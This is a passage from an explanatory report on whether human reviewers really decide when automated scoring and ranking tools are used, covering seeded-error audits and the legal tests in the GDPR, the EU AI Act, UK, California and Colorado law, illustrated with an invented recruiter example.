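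The evidence as a whole suggests that many Polish counsellors could not realistically override the tool, mainly because they lacked time or were afraid to. The interview times, the warning and the managers' bans are much stronger evidence of this than the 0.58% override rate, which a very accurate tool could also have produced.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

When reviewers catch few of the seeded errors, the city needs to know whether they missed the rest or noticed them but didn't override. To find out, it can add a box to Paul's screen, marked "I doubt this", that only the auditor sees and that has no effect on the claim. Suppose reviewers tick the box on 36 of the 60 seeded errors but override only 15. They missed 24 errors, which better information or more time might help them notice. They noticed another 21 but let them stand, so for those the city should look at its permissions,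 forms and penalties.

Explaining a tool's recommendations is a popular but unreliable way to help people catch its errors. EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of machine recommendations. The clinicians chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Showing reviewers the original documents is safer than showing them a fluent summary of the tool's reasoning, because the documents may contain evidence against that reasoning. EDPS also reports that people defer less to a system if they have seen it fail during training, so old seeded errors are useful training material.

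| Failed condition | Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the need | The file lacks the facts | Blind colleagues miss the same errors | Put the original documents and the reasons for the score in the file |
| Seeing the need | Too little time | Letters stay unopened, and the catch rate falls when the queue grows | Raise the threshold or add reviewers |
| Seeing the need | The reviewer trusts the tool over her own judgment | Her correct first answers change once she sees the output | Train her on the tool's past failures, and have analysts watch for a general decline |
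| Being allowed | The software or a manager prevents overrides | She can't complete a test release, or one office has no overrides at all | Repair the function, and put the permission in writing |
| Being allowed | Approval comes late or never | Releases expire in the team leader's queue, or she reverses most of them | Let a release take effect unless she objects in time and gives a reason |
| Being able to afford it | Overriding takes more work than agreeing | Reviewers tick "I doubt this" but follow the tool, and the release form is long | Ask for the same short reason for either choice |
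| Being able to afford it | Blame or targets | Only wrong overrides lead to reprimands, or appraisals reward agreement | Treat both kinds of mistake alike, and remove the tool's output from appraisals |

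## Meeting the legal tests of human involvement

An organisation may have to convince a regulator or a court, as well as its own auditor, that its reviewers really make the decisions. If a tool made a decision alone, the person affected may be entitled to an explanation or a fresh review by a human, and the organisation may have needed a special legal ground for using the tool. Some of these duties do not apply when an employee made the decision, so organisations have a reason to name an employee as the decision-maker even when the tool decided. Lawmakers have therefore had to define how much that employee must do for the decision to count as human.

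One invented example is enough to compare the definitions. Nora, a recruiter, has an hour to review 80 applications for a job, or 45 seconds each. Software rented from a vendor ranks the applicants. Nora may choose anyone, but she looks at the ranking and hires the top applicant. Sam, who ranked 41st, receives a rejection although nobody has opened his application. His rejection is a harder case for the employer than the hire, because the person Nora hired has no reason to complain.

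### "Solely automated" in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

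Sam's rejection was probably "solely" automated under Article 22, even though Nora took part in it. In guidance they revised in 2018, European data-protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely" that would exclude any decision involving a person. Under the guidance, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must do more than make a token gesture, must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Nora had the authority, but she considered only Sam's rank.

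The employer would then have to qualify for one of the exceptions. Under the guidance, a company with tens of thousands of applications may need an automated sift before it can offer anyone a contract. An employer with 80 applications would struggle to make that argument, since a recruiter spending five minutes on each could read them all in a day.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of the circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so courts would still have to decide whether someone like Nora had played a real part in the decision.

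### When the score is already the decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which one company produced the score and a person at another company then made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the figure to banks. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

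The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. If the bank's refusal had been the only decision, the woman's rights regarding automated decisions would have applied only against the bank, which didn't know how the score worked, and not against the agency, which did.

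For Sam, this could make the vendor's ranking the decision, which would give the vendor duties towards him too. The employer could not easily fix this by having a second recruiter approve Nora's choice, because both would draw on the same list. But the court did not define "strongly". Suppose Nora interviewed the top ten applicants and chose among them entirely on her own judgment. The ranking would have had little influence on which of the ten got the job, but it would have fully determined Sam's rejection, so the answer should depend on which applicant's outcome the court examines.

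### Proof in the Uber and Ola cases

Uber closed the accounts of drivers its systems suspected of fraud, and said that specialist staff had reviewed the cases first. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not in April 2023, because Uber had not shown that the review was much more than a symbolic act. Among other things, Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge. In a parallel case against Ola, another taxi platform, the appeal court also applied Article 22 to automated scores for the probability that a driver was committing fraud.

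The rulings matter for Nora's employer mainly because Uber lost for lack of evidence. The drivers could not know what happened in Uber's review team, and the court did not expect them to. An employer that wants to rely on Nora's judgment should therefore keep a record of it. This would not help in Sam's case, because there is no judgment to record.

### European duties that apply even when a person decides

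The argument about "solely" largely doesn't arise under the EU's AI Act. The Act classes software for filtering and evaluating job applicants as high-risk, and the resulting duties apply whether or not a recruiter makes the final choice. Under Article 14, the vendor must design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its recommendations. Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

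"Support" is the most useful of these words for an overworked recruiter, since it is hard to argue that an employer that allows 45 seconds per file is supporting oversight. However, the Act sets no minimum time and doesn't specifically protect Nora if she rejects the tool's first choice and her own turns out badly. It entitles Sam to ask for a clear explanation of the tool's role in the decision, but the employer doesn't have to prove that Nora exercised independent judgment about him.

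These duties were due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. The delay doesn't affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, so employers need to review their procedures now.

The Platform Work Directive has the most direct rules on workload and blame, but it covers only companies that organise work through digital platforms, such as food-delivery apps. These companies must provide enough staff to oversee the effects of individual decisions that their automated systems make or support. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to override those decisions, and the company may not dismiss, discipline or penalise them for doing their job. A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Companies must also evaluate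 their systems at least every two years, with the involvement of workers' representatives.

If Nora recruited couriers for such a platform and her job included overseeing the ranking, the directive would address both of her likely problems by requiring the platform to have enough people for the work and forbidding it from punishing her for an override. It is less clear whether an ordinary recruiter who happens to see the ranking counts as an overseer, and a platform could try to limit the protection to a small compliance team.

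Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The provisions took effect on 5 February 2026.

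Nora's ranking is profiling, and she relied on nothing else. The ICO would probably treat Sam's rejection as solely automated, as it did the rejections of red-rated applicants whom a hiring manager had only glanced at. In its guidance on AI, the ICO has also told organisations that reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation, consider other information, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

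The consequences are milder than in the EU, which prohibits a rejection like Sam's unless one of three exceptions applies. British employers no longer need an exception for most solely automated decisions, although restrictions remain where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the employer must instead give Sam information about the decision and let him make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

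This makes the later human review more important. If Sam asks for human intervention and his file goes back to Nora for another 45 seconds, the safeguard will do him little good. The Act sets no standard for how much time a reviewer gets or what happens to a reviewer who reverses a decision, though a regulator could consider both when judging whether involvement was meaningful. The government can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful, which could clarify the test or lower it.

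### California's three conditions

California has written the test as a definition. Its privacy rules for automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027 to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains, a business substantially replaces a human when it uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement has three parts, and the reviewer must satisfy all of them:

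1. She knows how to interpret and use the output.
2. She reviews and analyses the output together with any other relevant information.
3. She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Nora satisfies the third condition and perhaps the first, but fails the second. The ranking has therefore substantially replaced her in Sam's case. If she had read his application and weighed it against the ranking, the rules would not have covered the same software.

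Nora's failure matters only if her employer is a covered business. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business is covered if it has annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. A covered employer has to tell applicants about the technology before using it, explain afterwards how it produced its output, and either offer a process without it or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, adds that the employer must assess the privacy risks before using such technology for hiring, pay, promotion or work assignments.

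Hiring has an exception that could leave Sam without an appeal. An employer need not offer an alternative process or an appeal if it uses the tool only to assess how well applicants could do the job, and the tool does this without unlawful discrimination. An employer who relies on the exception is in effect asserting that the ranking meets both conditions. Sam would still receive the notice and could ask how the tool had evaluated him, but nobody would have to read his application.

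A separate California law, SB 947, covers discipline and dismissal starting in July 2027. It would matter if Nora's employer used software to decide whether to fire her, but it doesn't protect rejected applicants.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado starts from the opposite assumption. Its Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which replaced a 2024 law that never took effect, starts on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The Act covers any tool that "materially influences" an important decision about a person in areas such as employment, lending, housing, health care, insurance and public benefits. It does not exempt small employers.

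The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) quotes the two conditions for material influence. The output must be more than a *de minimis* (negligible) factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. This covers far more than a test of whether the tool decided alone. In *Loomis*, the court allowed a score to inform a sentence but not determine it. Colorado's test avoids the difficulty of separating the two, because informing the decision can be enough.

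In August 2026 the department published two possible definitions of *de minimis*. Under the first, a factor was negligible only if its effect was trifling or incidental. Under the second, it could be negligible if other, independent factors played a significantly larger role. Suppose Nora gave the ranking a weight of 30% and her own interviews 70%. The ranking's effect would not be trifling, so it would not be negligible under the first definition. It might be under the second, because the interviews counted for more than twice as much. The law blog Byte Back (2026) expected the second definition to make it easier for companies to escape the Act. The department chose the second for its October draft, and the US Chamber of Commerce welcomed the choice.

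Colorado's attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the text. If a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, Rule 6.2 presumes that it had a material influence. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of how the person who decided went about it:

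- The decision-maker independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the tool's output.
- They had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- They had the authority to conduct their own review.
- They had the expertise to understand the subject.
- The employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

Neither August version mentioned time. The addition matters because an employer can give an overloaded recruiter authority at no cost, but has to pay for the hours she needs to use that authority.

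Rule 6.3 applies the presumption to hiring. If a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score, the score is still presumed to have had a material influence because it "was seen by the decision maker during the decision". The manager can probably rebut this by producing evidence of the review. But the rebuttal fails if the manager reads only the ranking and picks whoever comes first, as Nora did.

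### What Sam could do in Colorado

Because the tool influenced Sam's rejection, he has several rights. According to Staney, the employer has 30 days to send him a disclosure that explains the tool's role, and 15 days to answer if he asks for more information. If he asks for a human to review the decision, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. AI may not assist with that review, so the employer can't have a second model summarise his application for the manager reviewing it.

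In its August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, the Colorado Department of Law proposed detailed disclosures. An employer would have had to describe the roles of both the tool and the human reviewers, and state the main reasons for the decision. Citing "internal standards or policies" would not have been enough. In one example, an employer owed a software developer a disclosure after a tool declined to recommend her for promotion, even though two people had reviewed the result. An employer that could not explain how the tool had influenced a decision would not have complied.

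The Act requires the employer to offer human review only to the extent commercially reasonable. Sam can correct wrong facts about himself, such as a missing qualification, but Zweifel-Keegan notes that he cannot correct scores, predictions or opinions. If the tool had read his application accurately and ranked him 41st for a bad reason, only human review would help him.

Sam can't sue under the Act either. According to a summary by the Colorado House Democrats, the Act creates no new right for individuals to go to court. Only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. Existing discrimination law still applies.

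No one is enforcing the Act yet. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Staney reports that a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules on xAI's challenge. The adopted rules were not yet final on 3 December. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but there is no set date from which the state can penalise employers.

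### The argument over the presumption

Business groups objected to the presumption throughout the drafting. In the October draft, it applied when the decision-maker had seen an output about the person and the decision was consistent with that output. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confused correlation with causation. The presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer reached the same conclusion on independent grounds, so the rule would penalise accurate tools and make careful review less worthwhile.

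A hypothetical example shows that the objection has some force. Suppose 100 hiring managers see a tool's first choice. Half copy it, and the other half assess the candidates independently and choose the same person 70% of the time. Then 85 decisions match the tool, but managers made 35 of those, about 41%, independently. The October presumption would have been wrong about all 35 until the managers produced their evidence.

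But without a presumption, somebody would have to show that the other 50 managers had copied the tool. Sam can't do that, because he doesn't know what Nora opened or how long she spent on it. The employer can find out from its own software. In the Uber case, too, only the company could say what its reviewers had done. It is usually fairer to ask for proof from the side that has the evidence, especially when the consequences of failing to provide it are small. In Colorado, an employer that can't rebut the presumption owes the applicant a notice and perhaps a review, but whether it discriminated is a separate question.

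The Chamber asked the department to drop the condition about consistency. In the adopted text that Staney quotes, reviewing the output appears to be enough to trigger the presumption, and a decision that departs from the output now counts as evidence for the employer. If so, dropping the condition widened the presumption. In the example above, it would cover all 100 managers, although the 15 who chose somebody else could cite that choice as evidence.

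Rewarding departures could lead an employer to encourage recruiters to reject the tool's first choice now and then, so that it has something to show the attorney general. Such a departure would prove little about Sam, the applicant in 41st place. If Nora hired the second name on the list, she would have disagreed with the tool about two people but still followed it on Sam. Regulators should therefore ask whether the employer departed from the tool's output for the person who complained.

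AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, wanted more protection for fixed rules. It said that a documented policy often settles a credit decision, such as an automatic refusal after a bankruptcy or below a minimum credit score, and asked the department to accept such cut-offs as evidence against material influence. The October draft did recognise consistently applied cut-offs. This makes sense for a bankruptcy rule, which would produce the same refusal whatever the tool's output, but less sense for a minimum score if the score comes from an automated model. Under the SCHUFA ruling, refusing nearly everyone below a certain score shows how strongly a lender draws on the score, whereas AFSA would count the same cut-off as a factor independent of the tool.

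Crenshaw went further and asked that the Act exempt simple threshold and "if-then" tools because they exercise no discretion of their own. That is true of the software, but the person who picked the threshold exercised discretion over every applicant. An exemption would leave that choice unexamined just because the program was simple.

Other groups sought an exemption for human review. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, argued that a tool does not influence a decision when it only sorts cases for a person to review. Whether that is true depends on what happens to the cases the tool doesn't pick out. If Nora had read all 80 applications her software sorted, the order might not have mattered much. But she stopped after the first, so the order determined Sam's result.

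CTA, a trade association for consumer technology companies, wanted the rules to exclude any tool whose output is "independently reviewed by a human with override authority". The adopted rule is similar, since independent review and authority both help to rebut the presumption. The two differ mostly on proof. If an employer could claim the exemption by declaring its reviewers independent, Nora's authority on paper would be enough to qualify.

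Consumer groups raised this concern before the department published its draft. EPIC, CFA and Fairplay's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026) urged the department to make clear that a human "rubber stamp" does not exempt a decision. The groups called for broad protection because the legislature had already amended the law heavily to ease the burden on business. They considered the October draft a positive step, but according to EPIC, its lawyer Kara Williams told the October hearing that many of the rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility". The adopted hiring example addresses part of this concern, since an employer who only picks the top name cannot use the rebuttal.

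A written record is only partial evidence that a recruiter reviewed a candidate, because a company could give each recruiter a template sentence, such as "I independently reviewed the candidate's experience", to paste into every file. The Riyadh hospitals' menus of override reasons suggest that such records quickly become meaningless. The attorney general would have to compare the sentences with logs of what the recruiters opened.

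The two sides also disagreed about the threshold for coverage and the timing. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) pointed out that a "non-de minimis factor" is a much lower threshold than California's "replace or substantially replace", so an employer with staff in both states could find the same tool covered in only one. In October, business groups from technology, banking and other industries pressed for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general's office offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted, which Crenshaw considered too vague to plan around. The court's pause has given employers extra time, but they can't know how much.

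### The tests compared

All the tests in the table require the reviewer to have authority in some form. They differ more on whether the reviewer must have time for the review and on who has to prove that the review was real.

| Rules | Knowledge | Time | Authority | Independence | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with guidance | Competence to change the decision | Not mentioned | To change the decision | Reviewer considers all relevant data | Company must show real involvement, as in the Uber case |
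| EU AI Act | Competence, training, awareness of automation bias | At most implied by "support" | To disregard or reverse the output | Tool must allow it | No proof needed for each decision |
| Platform Work Directive | Competence and training | Enough staff for oversight | To override | Protection from punishment | Evaluation at least every two years |
| United Kingdom, with guidance | Competence to disagree | Not mentioned | To go against the output | Reviewer weighs other information | Company must be able to show compliance |
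| California | How to interpret and use the output | Not mentioned | To make or change the decision | Reviewer analyses other relevant information | No presumption that the tool mattered |
| Colorado | Expertise in the subject | Time reasonably necessary | To conduct an independent review | Review of substantial other information | Employer must rebut a presumption |

All of these tests require more than formal authority. Even California's requires the reviewer to analyse something, and a recruiter with 45 seconds per application will usually fail it. Workload therefore matters indirectly under most of the rules. But an employer that reads only the text could conclude that it has complied once it has trained Nora and given her an override button. Colorado's rules and the Platform Work Directive make the hours she needs much harder to overlook.

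The legal tests can miss the effect of blame. A second recruiter, Ben, has a whole week for the 80 applications and reads each one carefully. His appraisal depends on how often he agrees with the ranking, so he hires the top name even though he thinks Sam is better. Ben understands the output, has analysed the other information and is allowed to choose anyone, which satisfies California's three conditions. He probably has most of the evidence he needs in Colorado too, because fear of a poor appraisal isn't on the list. A court applying the GDPR might ask whether he had any real influence on the result, but it would have to learn about the appraisal first.

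Only the Platform Work Directive expressly protects a reviewer in Ben's position, and only if he works for a platform and counts as an overseer. Elsewhere, lawmakers could close much of this gap in protection by adding to their tests the question of whether the reviewer could have disagreed without being penalised. Colorado's attorney general could already consider this when assessing whether Ben truly had the authority to act on his own review, though employers will argue that authority means only permission.

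The simplest approach for an employer that operates in several of these places is to prepare for Colorado's list and add protection from blame. For each rejected applicant, the employer should be able to show which documents the recruiter opened, how much time she had, and a sentence on what she concluded. It should also keep the formula used to appraise her. For Nora's vacancy, the employer would have to either pay for most of a day's reading or tell Sam that software rejected him.
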